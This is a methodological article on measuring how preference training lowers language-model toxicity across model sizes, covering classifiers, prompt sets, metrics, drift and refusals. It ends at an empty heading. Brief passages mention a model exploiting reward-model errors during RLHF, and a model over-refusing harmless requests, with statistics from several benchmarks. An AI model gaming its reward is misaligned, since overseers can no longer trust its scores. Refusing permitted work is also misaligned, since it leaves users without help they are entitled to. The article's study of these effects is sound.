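# How the toxicity reduction from preference training changes with language model size

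## Base models, preference training and toxicity scores

Language models learn from web text, which contains insults, slurs and threats, so they can produce these too. Developers usually reduce this with preference training, in which they collect judgements of which of two or more outputs is better and tune the model towards the preferred ones. The tuned model tends to write less toxic text than the original. But a reduction at one model size may not carry over to another, which matters to anyone who tests a method on a small model to save money and then relies on the result for a large one.

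A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This training does not specifically reward answering a question or staying civil. If the text so far looks like a hostile forum thread, a hostile reply is a likely continuation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, explains that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

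A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Ouyang and colleagues used models with 1.3 billion (1.3B), 6B and 175B parameters. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) used seven sizes from 13 million (13M) to 52B, each roughly four times the last. Its counts leave out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Based on the vocabulary and proportions given in the paper, the table would add about 34 million parameters to the 13M model, well over twice the number counted, but only about 1% to the 52B model. Size labels for small models are therefore not exactly comparable across families.

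### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference training. The InstructGPT models are a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues document each training stage.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. SFT alone changes the model considerably, which is one reason to treat the SFT model separately from the base and final models when comparing toxicity.

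Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

Those pairs train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. If *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred reply and *y⁻* the rejected one, training minimises

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

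where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the odds that a contractor would prefer one reply to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The target is a noisy one, because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6B reward model throughout, even for the 175B model, so in their comparison across sizes the judge stays the same size while the model under training grows.

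The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The SFT model receives a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. Left unchecked, this can go wrong. The reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and training may settle on replies that exploit its errors. The reward therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

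R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reply, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reply has probability 0.20 under the model being trained and 0.05 under the SFT model. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the reply's reward by about 0.14.

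The average of the logarithm over the new model's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probability distribution has moved from the old one's. Training maximises the average reward model score minus β times this divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model puts more weight on replies that were improbable under the old one. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to its starting point, including its tendency to write toxic text, and so limits how far training can shift it towards replies the reward model favours.

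Preference training need not push a model toward politeness. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when judging training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Plain PPO made the models worse at some standard language tasks, so they also trained a variant, PPO-ptx, to keep raising the probability of ordinary pretraining text as well as the reward. Unless otherwise specified, "InstructGPT" refers to the PPO-ptx models.

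### Related methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. Rejection sampling generates several replies to the same prompt, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the best-scoring one to show to the user or use as a new training example.

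Anthropic's early work also uses a much simpler method, the HHH prompt (for helpful, honest and harmless). It consists of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant behaves well. The prompt is placed before the user's request, and the base model tends to continue in the same manner. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing to help with something harmful, so any such refusal goes beyond imitating the examples.

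A prefix of that length takes up context space and computing time at every use, and context distillation removes the need for it. Askell and colleagues fine-tuned a model to minimize the KL divergence between its predictions without the prompt and the original model's predictions with it. Neither the HHH prompt nor context distillation uses human comparisons, so a fall in toxicity from either is not an effect of preference training, which makes them useful baselines for it.

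### What a toxicity score measures

A comparison across model sizes may require millions of outputs, too many for people to read, so researchers score them with a classifier. For most of the past decade, they have usually used Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack, but research on language models mostly uses the general toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1.

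Annotators could apply this definition loosely. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a critical review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators' instructions let them mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. They also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it could miss abuse late in a long answer.

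Researchers disagree about how to interpret a Perspective score. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) also treated the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it, and labelled a text toxic if it scored above 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues reject this interpretation because Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, a balance found in hardly any real body of text. If 80% of texts scoring 0.8 are toxic in the balanced set, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 17% in a body of text where only 5% is toxic.

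Hartmann and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, but the problem matters less when comparing two models. If the same version of the classifier scores both, a lower score is still evidence of less toxic text, even if a score of 0.3 does not mean that three readers in ten would object. A bigger problem is that the classifier was trained on human comments. Gehman and colleagues checked it by hand on two samples of 100 texts. Their judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of human-written web documents but only 80% of outputs from GPT-2, a small OpenAI base model, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

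Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. New measurements after that will need other classifiers, many of which descend from BERT, a Google language model that researchers commonly adapt to classify text. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's training on nearly 1.5 million Reddit comments from communities that the site had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. The resulting model must be fine-tuned on labelled examples before it can work as a classifier, which returns a probability that a text belongs to the labelled class.

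The training labels determine what the probability refers to. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT separately on three collections of tweets. The positive class was offensive language, including stray swearing, in the first; abuse aimed at a person or group in the second; and hate speech against migrants or women in the third. A score of 0.7 from one of these versions is not comparable with 0.7 from another or from Perspective.

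### Where the prompts come from

A model's toxicity depends heavily on the text it has to continue, and three collections supply most of the prompts in this literature.

For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues drew English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they took 25,000 from each of four equal bands of the score, 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for the model to complete. Only about 22,000 of these prompts score 0.5 or more, although half of the full sentences did, because the offensive words are usually in only one half of a sentence. A prompt averages just under 12 tokens.

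*ToxiGen* addresses a different kind of harm, implicit toxicity, which means stereotypes and insinuations without swearwords or slurs. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) collected sentences about 13 minority groups, benign ones from news and blogs and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit, and prompted GPT-3 with lists of them to generate similar ones. The resulting dataset has 274,186 statements, about half of them generated from toxic lists, and 98.2% contain no explicit profanity or slur. For about 14,000 statements, they also used a HateBERT classifier adversarially. At each token, the program combined GPT-3's probabilities with the classifier's to produce toxic text that the classifier would label benign, or benign text that it would label toxic.

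ToxiGen labels each statement by the list used to generate it, not by readers' judgments, and these labels are rough. In a sample of statements that GPT-3 wrote from toxic lists without the adversarial step, annotators judged 67.7% to be toxic.

Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen to improve classifiers. Evaluators have since also used its text as prompts for language models, and used classifiers fine-tuned on it to score the replies. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen raised HateBERT's accuracy at separating toxic from benign statements from 0.57 to 0.96 on held-out ToxiGen text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned version reached only 0.66 to 0.71 on three sets of human-written text. A classifier of this type is much better at recognising implicit toxicity written by GPT-3 than by people, and an evaluation that relies on one has the same weakness.

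Both of these sets are in English. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, extended the half-a-text method to 17 languages. They scraped more than 100 million web documents, sampled across the same four Perspective bands, and cut whole documents in half, whereas Gehman and colleagues had cut sentences. The set has 425,000 prompts, 25,000 per language, with an average length of about 400 tokens. In nine languages they could not find enough toxic text, partly because one of their sources had removed pages containing words from a blocklist. They filled the gap with machine translations, which make up 16.8% of the set.

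### From scores to a single figure

Suppose there are *N* prompts and the model writes *K* completions for each, and let sᵢⱼ be the toxicity score of completion *j* to prompt *i*. Three summaries are in common use:

Average toxicity = (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity rate = (number of completions with sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5) / NK

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

If four completions of one prompt have toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.90, the average toxicity is 0.30, the toxicity rate is 25% and the maximum is 0.90. If tuning lowers the worst score to 0.48 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to about 0.20, the rate to zero and the maximum to 0.48. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a study appears to find a modest reduction in toxicity or its complete elimination.

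Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of completions, because each extra completion is another chance of a toxic one. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, writing without a prompt, had an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 completions and 0.65 over 100. They sampled 25 completions of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, whereas Jain and colleagues sampled 10 of up to 512, so the two studies' figures cannot be compared directly.

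Both groups also report the share of prompts for which at least one completion scores 0.5 or higher, called "toxicity probability" or "empirical probability". This share is easy to confuse with the toxicity rate, but it is far higher. If every completion had an independent 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of prompts would produce at least one toxic completion in 25 tries. GPT-3's figure of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts therefore means that about half of the prompts produced at least one toxic completion, not that half of the completions were toxic.

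The effect of size can be studied with a series of checkpoint pairs, each consisting of a base model and the preference-trained model made from it at the same size. B(n) is the toxicity of the base model with *n* parameters, and P(n) is the toxicity of the preference-trained model. Both are measured on the same prompts, with the same measure and an unchanged classifier, and the comparison accounts for refusals, which classifiers normally score as harmless. The reduction at each size is either the difference B(n) − P(n) or that difference as a share of B(n). Whether the reduction grows, stays the same or shrinks as *n* increases can depend on which version is used.

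## Choosing comparable checkpoints and scoring their outputs

### Checkpoint pairs

To isolate the effect of size, checkpoint pairs should differ from one another in size and as little else as possible. This usually means using one developer's series, with the same pretraining data and tuning recipe at every size. Mixing developers gives more data points, but differences between their data can hide an effect of size. Across all the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was only 0.015. But within Pythia, a series that holds the pretraining data and other settings constant, the models with 1B parameters or more were more toxic than the 70M one.

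Some series have only a base or only a tuned checkpoint available. Microsoft did not release base versions of its Phi models, so *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) could compare base and tuned versions only for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The tuned checkpoint should also be the developer's own, because further training by other people can undo the reduction in toxicity. Hawkins and colleagues trained the tuned Gemma-2B for one pass over Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The model's toxicity rate rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, above the base model's 5.0%.

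Readers of published claims also need to check what "base model" means. In research on further fine-tuning, it often means the already tuned model that the researchers started from. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, so its comparisons with "base" do not measure the effect of preference training.

Training involves random choices, so the same recipe can produce somewhat different models. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1B Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Most model series have only one training run per size, so a small difference between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

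### Chat template or plain continuation

A chat template is a set of markers that shows a tuned model where the user's message ends and its reply should begin. Base models have no template, and the usual toxicity prompts are half-finished texts, not requests. The evaluator can give both models the bare text, or add the template to the tuned model's prompt only. The first option keeps the input identical, so any difference comes from the parameters. The second is closer to how people use the tuned model, but it measures the combined effect of the template and the training.

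*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) compared prompt templates on Llama chat models fine-tuned on school mathematics, and found that the models were generally safer with the chat markers than without them. Leaving out the chat template can therefore make preference training look less effective than it is in normal use.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a different kind of training, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The training made models from three families fulfil more harmful requests, both with and without the template. The size of the increase varied with the format, and no single part of the template explained it across families. A finding that tuning lowers toxicity may therefore hold when the format changes, but a finding that the reduction grows with model size is less likely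 to hold, because it depends on how large the reduction is in each model.

The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, needs the same care. The Llama 2 developers recommended one that asks for safe answers, and its effect would be added to that of the training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) treats the system prompt as a separate experimental condition. It runs toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with instructions to simply continue the text, to write toxic text, or to avoid toxic text. Jain and colleagues used only the templates required by each model's documentation and added no instructions, which is a sensible default.

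It is best to run the tuned models in both formats and keep each format the same at every size. If a template is missing or wrong at one size, the curve may jump there. Reading about twenty outputs from each model usually reveals the problem, because the affected model may, for example, write the user's next message or print stray markers.

### Temperature and number of samples

Temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At temperature *T*, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As *T* approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. If an insult has a 5% chance of coming next and a harmless word has the other 95%, the insult's chance drops to about 1.5% at temperature 0.7 and to zero under greedy decoding.

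Greedy decoding takes little compute and is almost repeatable, but it misses toxic text that a model writes only occasionally. Sampling catches more of that text, but its results are noisier. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four tuned models of 7B to 12B parameters on 876 harmful requests, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed between seeds on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

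Raising the temperature can make a model look better or worse. In Larsen's tests, compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the text became too incoherent to help with anything. Fraser and colleagues got more harmful answers from their Llama models at 0.7 than at 0, but found no clear difference for Mistral 7B. Evaluators should therefore use the same temperature for every model in a size comparison, and ideally repeat the comparison at a second temperature.

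For average toxicity, extra prompts are usually worth more than extra samples per prompt. With *N* prompts and *K* samples each, the standard error of the average is roughly

√( s_b²/N + s_w²/(NK) )

where s_b is the standard deviation between prompts and s_w the standard deviation between samples of the same prompt. If both are 0.15, then 10,000 outputs give a standard error of about 0.005 when they come from 1,000 prompts, and about 0.003 when they come from 5,000. For expected maximum toxicity, which rises with *K*, every model needs the same *K*.

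Duplicate completions can also distort the toxicity rate. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford. HELM takes five completions per prompt and counts identical ones once, but still divides by five. A model that writes the same toxic sentence five times therefore gets a toxicity rate of 20%, while one that writes five different toxic sentences gets 100%.

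Two studies of Llama-2-7B show how much the evaluation set-up can affect the measured reduction. Jain and colleagues found that average toxicity fell from 0.271 in the base model to 0.093 in the chat model, a relative reduction of 66%. Hawkins and colleagues found that the toxicity rate for the same pair fell from 9.2% to 6.3%, a relative reduction of 32%. The two groups used different prompts, classifiers, temperatures, output lengths and measures, so the gap has no single obvious cause. On the 1,000 prompts that Hawkins and colleagues drew at random from RealToxicityPrompts, the rate rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, a difference of six outputs, which is well within sampling error.

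### Output length

A longer output has more chances to contain something toxic. If each stretch of 100 characters has an independent 2% chance of containing an insult, an output of 96 characters contains one about 2% of the time and an output of 524 characters about 10% of the time. The classifier may partly offset this by scoring an insult lower when polite text surrounds it.

A model may score low on toxicity because its completions are short and poor. Jain and colleagues suspected this of BLOOMZ-560M, the smallest model in the multilingual, instruction-tuned BLOOMZ family. It had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models they compared, but its outputs averaged only 96 characters, against 209 for Aya 101, another multilingual model, and 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

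| Model | Average toxicity, high-resource languages | Average toxicity, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-560M | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 0.176 | 0.198 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.173 | 0.219 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 0.182 | 0.222 |

In the languages with the most available text, toxicity seems to rise with model size, but 0.034 of the 0.040 rise comes between the two smallest models, and the trend is almost flat without BLOOMZ-560M. In the languages with less text, toxicity still rises from 0.198 to 0.222 when that model is excluded. Output length may therefore explain most of the rise in the languages with the most text, but it is hard to be sure without the output lengths of the larger BLOOMZ models.

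If a small base model writes fragments while its tuned version writes paragraphs, the base model's toxicity score could be too low for a fair comparison, making the reduction at that size look too small.

Models can stop early, so output lengths can differ even under a common token limit. It is better to score both the full text and the same opening stretch of every output, such as the first 50 tokens, and to report the average length and the share of empty or very short outputs. Forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point would also equalise lengths, but the extra text may be nonsense. A short window misses toxicity that appears late in an answer.

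### When the classifier changes

Perspective API is a remote service that Jigsaw retrained without letting users choose a version, so the same text could get different scores on different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives 49%. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

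Some of the change was clearly an improvement. The toxicity score of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, presumably because the older version had treated the first word of the club's name as toxic. Scores for some prompts with inventive swearing rose. But using a better classifier on only half of the outputs still makes a comparison unreliable.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored published outputs from 37 models in HELM, which was then about six months old. The toxicity rate changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. Three tuned OpenAI models, listed here from smallest to largest, show what this can do to an apparent size trend:

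| Model | Published toxicity rate | Same outputs, rescored in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The largest of the three models is the least toxic in the published figures, but the most toxic when the same outputs are rescored. Neither ordering is strong evidence about the effect of size, because the differences are small and text-davinci-002 belongs to a later generation.

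Drift is especially awkward when an evaluator takes old published scores for the base models and scores only the tuned models afresh. The apparent reduction is then

B_old(n) − P_new(n) = [ B_new(n) − P_new(n) ] + [ B_old(n) − B_new(n) ]

The first bracket is the real reduction, measured with the new version of the classifier, and the second is drift. If the new version gives the base model 0.30 and the tuned model 0.10, the reduction is 0.20. If the old version had given the base model 0.40, comparing that score with the tuned model's new score would give 0.30, of which 0.10 is drift. Scores near zero have little room to fall, so the error is likely to be larger where the base model is more toxic. If larger base models are more toxic, drift alone could make the reduction appear to grow with model size.

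The drift varied between methods, so a single correction factor will not remove it. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored several methods for reducing toxicity and found that the expected maximum toxicity of one, UDDIA, had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Yet UDDIA compared less favorably with the other methods than it had in its developers' published results.

The remedy is to save every output as text and score all sizes, base and tuned, in one batch. Mixing the models' outputs in random order prevents a classifier change partway through from affecting only one size. For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend a control set of fixed texts. Scoring it before and after each batch shows whether the classifier has changed, and if it has, the whole series needs rescoring. The prompts also need new scores if the results separate toxic prompts from non-toxic ones. Otherwise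 the "toxic" group contains thousands of prompts that the current version scores as non-toxic, which makes the models look less toxic on that group than they are.

### Replacing Perspective API

Perspective is about to shut down. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no help with moving to another tool. Users who still have access can score a complete series of models before the shutdown. After that, adding a model to a series scored with Perspective will require rescoring all the saved outputs with another tool.

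Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts, including RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts, and they have since released them. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely a replacement for Perspective agrees with it on the same texts, but the release doesn't cover new model outputs.

Researchers already use several replacements. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) measures toxicity with the harassment score from OpenAI's moderation service. The service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change the model behind its standard name, so scores can still drift. Detoxify, which they describe as the most used open alternative, avoids this problem because users can keep a fixed copy. However, it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic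 regardless of tone or intent.

Other open classifiers use RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Hawkins and colleagues used one that detects only abuse aimed at groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, so it should give a personal insult a low score. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses a RoBERTa classifier to choose the preferred and rejected answers for one version of its training. A classifier used this way should not be the only measure of the result, because the model may have learned the classifier's errors.

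Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, covers more than toxicity. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between its scores and Perspective's. But about 94% of the English prompts it flagged as unsafe fell under sexual content and only 4% under violence and hate, so a fall in its score could just reflect less sexual text.

A general-purpose language model can also act as the classifier. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) compared two small models' ratings of social media posts with human ratings and found correlations of 0.77 for GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for a Gemma 3 model. The study used the Gemma model because it cost about a tenth as much. A model's ratings depend on its instructions, so the evaluator has to publish the instructions and keep them fixed.

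For a new size comparison, an open classifier with a fixed version is probably the best main measure, with a second classifier and a sample of human judgements as checks. Thresholds do not transfer between classifiers, and they can differ between studies that use the same one. *ModelCitizens* (2025) counted text as toxic only if its Perspective score was above 0.7, while most work on language models uses 0.5.

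Human checks matter partly because classifiers make systematic errors. Hartmann and colleagues review evidence that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to African-American English and to harmless sentences that named an identity, such as "I am a gay man". If tuning makes a larger model avoid such topics or dialects, its score can fall even if its outputs are no less abusive. Classifiers also miss much implicit toxicity, so a text with a low score may still be harmful.

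### Refusals

A refusal and a polite, complete answer both score close to zero. The toxicity rate alone cannot distinguish a model that has learned to answer without abuse from one that has stopped answering. If ρ is the share of prompts that the model refuses and τ is the toxicity rate among the remaining outputs, then, treating every refusal as non-toxic,

toxicity rate = (1 − ρ) · τ

Consider an invented example in which both base models have a toxicity rate of 20% on 1,000 provocative prompts and never refuse. The tuned models give these results:

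| | Smaller tuned model | Larger tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 550 |
| Toxic answers | 45 | 45 |
| Toxicity rate, all outputs | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Toxicity rate, non-refusals | 5% | 10% |
| Refusals of 200 harmless prompts | 4 (2%) | 60 (30%) |

Preference training lowers the overall toxicity rate by 15.5 percentage points at both sizes. But among the requests each model answers, the larger model's responses are toxic twice as often as the smaller model's, and the larger model refuses nearly a third of harmless requests. Judged by the overall rate alone, preference training would seem to work equally well at both sizes.

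The toxicity rate among non-refusals is also hard to compare, because the two models answer different prompts. The larger model may have refused the mild prompts and answered the difficult ones, or the reverse. Comparing toxicity only on prompts that both models answered removes this difference, but those prompts may be few and unrepresentative.

Fraser and colleagues show that refusal and toxicity don't always change together in real models. They asked models for hate speech, removed the refusals and scored the remaining answers with Perspective. As they fine-tuned a Mistral model on Dolly, its answers became more toxic on average and more variable. A Llama model also fulfilled more harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. Some of its answers technically fulfilled the request with essentially harmless text.

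Counting refusals by searching for apologies can create a false size trend, because models word their refusals differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found apologies or regret in 14% of refusals from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 61% of those from Qwen3-32B. If both models refused 40% of prompts, the search would give refusal rates of about 6% for the smaller model and 24% for the larger. The error would also differ between model families, since the wording of refusals barely differed between the 8B and 70B Llama models in the same study.

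A language model that reads the whole answer judges better, but still imperfectly. The two judges that Larsen used agreed on 89.1% of labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's label changed at least once across the 20 settings for 32% of requests, and the other's for 27.3%. The same judge should therefore score every model size, and partial answers should have their own category, since a model can decline in the first sentence and comply in the second.

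Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure needless refusals using safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. The evidence does not suggest that these refusals consistently rise or fall with model size. *FalseReject* (2025) found that Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78.43% of its harmless prompts, while the far larger Llama-3.1-405B complied with 56.28%. *aiXamine* (2025) found the opposite over smaller size differences, with Llama 3.2 doing better at 3B than at 1B and Qwen2.5 doing better at 14B than at 7B.

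A model's family may affect its refusals and compliance more than its size does. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested several families on ToxiGen and found that needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests varied less within families than between them, although neither difference between families was statistically significant. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which gave models personas, also found that needless refusals depended more on the choice of model than on its size. An evaluator cannot safely assume that the rate of needless refusals measured at one size holds at others.

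## Computing the reduction and comparing it across sizes

### Three measures of the reduction

Three measures describe the change from the base model's toxicity rate, B(n), to the preference-trained model's, P(n):

Absolute reduction = B(n) − P(n)

Relative reduction = [B(n) − P(n)] / B(n) = 1 − P(n)/B(n)

Odds ratio = [B(n) / (1 − B(n))] / [P(n) / (1 − P(n))]

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a toxicity rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a higher ratio means a larger reduction. The first two measures also work for average scores, but the odds ratio can only be computed from a rate.

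In this invented example, the three measures give different answers about the effect of size:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's toxicity rate | 10% | 20% |
| Tuned model's toxicity rate | 2% | 4% |
| Absolute reduction | 8 points | 16 points |
| Relative reduction | 80% | 80% |
| Odds ratio | 5.4 | 6.0 |

Tuning cuts the rate to a fifth at both sizes, but the odds ratio still rises. It equals B/P multiplied by (1 − P)/(1 − B), and the second factor grows from 1.09 to 1.20 as the rates rise. The measures can also move in opposite directions. If the larger tuned model had a rate of 6%, the absolute reduction would still grow, to 14 points, but the relative reduction would fall to 70% and the odds ratio to 3.9.

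Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better in one group of patients than in another. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (Kowall, Stang and Rathmann, 2025) gives the example of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The gain is 3 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second, but the drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both. For language models, the relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the base rate. If the base rate differs between sizes and training has any effect, the absolute reduction, the relative reduction or both must change with size, so a claim that the reduction "grows with size" is unclear unless the measure is specified.

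The absolute reduction is the best measure for estimating how many toxic outputs preference training prevents. In the example, training prevents 80,000 toxic outputs per million at the smaller size and 160,000 at the larger. The relative reduction is better for judging whether a method works as well on a large model as on a small one, or for predicting a large model's tuned rate from its base rate. The odds ratio is mainly useful when toxicity rates are high, or in a regression across many sizes, where it keeps predicted rates between 0 and 100%. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) warn in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that the odds ratio is easy to misread because it always looks more impressive than the ratio of the two rates. In the example, an odds ratio of 6.0 corresponds to a fivefold fall in toxicity.

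Someone choosing a model to deploy also needs P(n) itself. The larger model in the example has the bigger absolute reduction, but after tuning it still writes toxic text twice as often as the smaller one. Publishing B(n) and P(n) for every size is best, since readers can calculate all three measures from them.

### The floor effect

A toxicity rate cannot fall below zero. If the tuned models reach zero at every size, the absolute reduction equals the base models' rate B(n), the relative reduction is 100%, and the odds ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. If larger base models are more toxic, the absolute reduction therefore grows with size, but it would grow just as much if a program replaced every output with blank text. This problem arises with Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, which score at or near zero at every size on one common test.

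*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists ways to handle zero counts, including reporting only the absolute difference and applying a continuity correction (usually adding 0.5 to each count). The correction makes the odds ratio calculable but does not solve the underlying problem. If two base models produce 100 and 200 toxic outputs out of 1,000 each and their tuned versions produce none, the corrected odds ratios are about 223 and 501, and the increase again comes entirely from the base models.

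A model that produces no toxic outputs in a test can still have a true rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no toxic output in *n* independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. If none of 1,000 outputs is toxic, the limit is about 0.3%. Two tuned models with true rates of 0.25% and 0.01%, a 25-fold difference, could both produce no toxic outputs in a test of that size. The rule applies only to independent outputs, so 25 completions for each of 40 prompts provide less assurance than one completion for each of 1,000 prompts.

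Average toxicity scores have a floor above zero, because a classifier can rarely rule out toxicity completely and so gives even polite text a small positive score. The floor is higher for expected maximum toxicity, which uses the highest of several scores. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) combined three methods other than preference training to make a 1.4B model less toxic. When the model wrote without a prompt, the chance of at least one of 25 outputs being toxic fell to 0.00, but the expected maximum was still 0.11. They questioned whether further improvements at such low levels would be meaningful. Similarly, *DecodingTrust* (2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT models, reports an expected maximum just under 0.13 on non-toxic prompts, although only about 1% of those prompts produced a toxic output.

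Scoring rules can create a floor too. *TriEval* (2026) gives every refusal a score of 0.05, so a model that refused every request would average 0.05.

If harmless text scores above zero, the relative reduction can show a false trend across model sizes. Suppose harmless text averages 0.05, the smaller base model averages 0.10, and the larger one averages 0.20. If both tuned models write only harmless text, the relative reductions are 50% and 75%, even though training removed all the toxicity at both sizes. The absolute reduction avoids this distortion because the score for harmless text cancels out in the subtraction.

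Measured toxicity rates can also stay above zero even when a model produces no toxic text, because classifiers sometimes flag harmless text. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong reductions in toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the classifier's high scores. Much of a tuned model's remaining toxicity rate may therefore be classifier error.

### Getting scores off the floor

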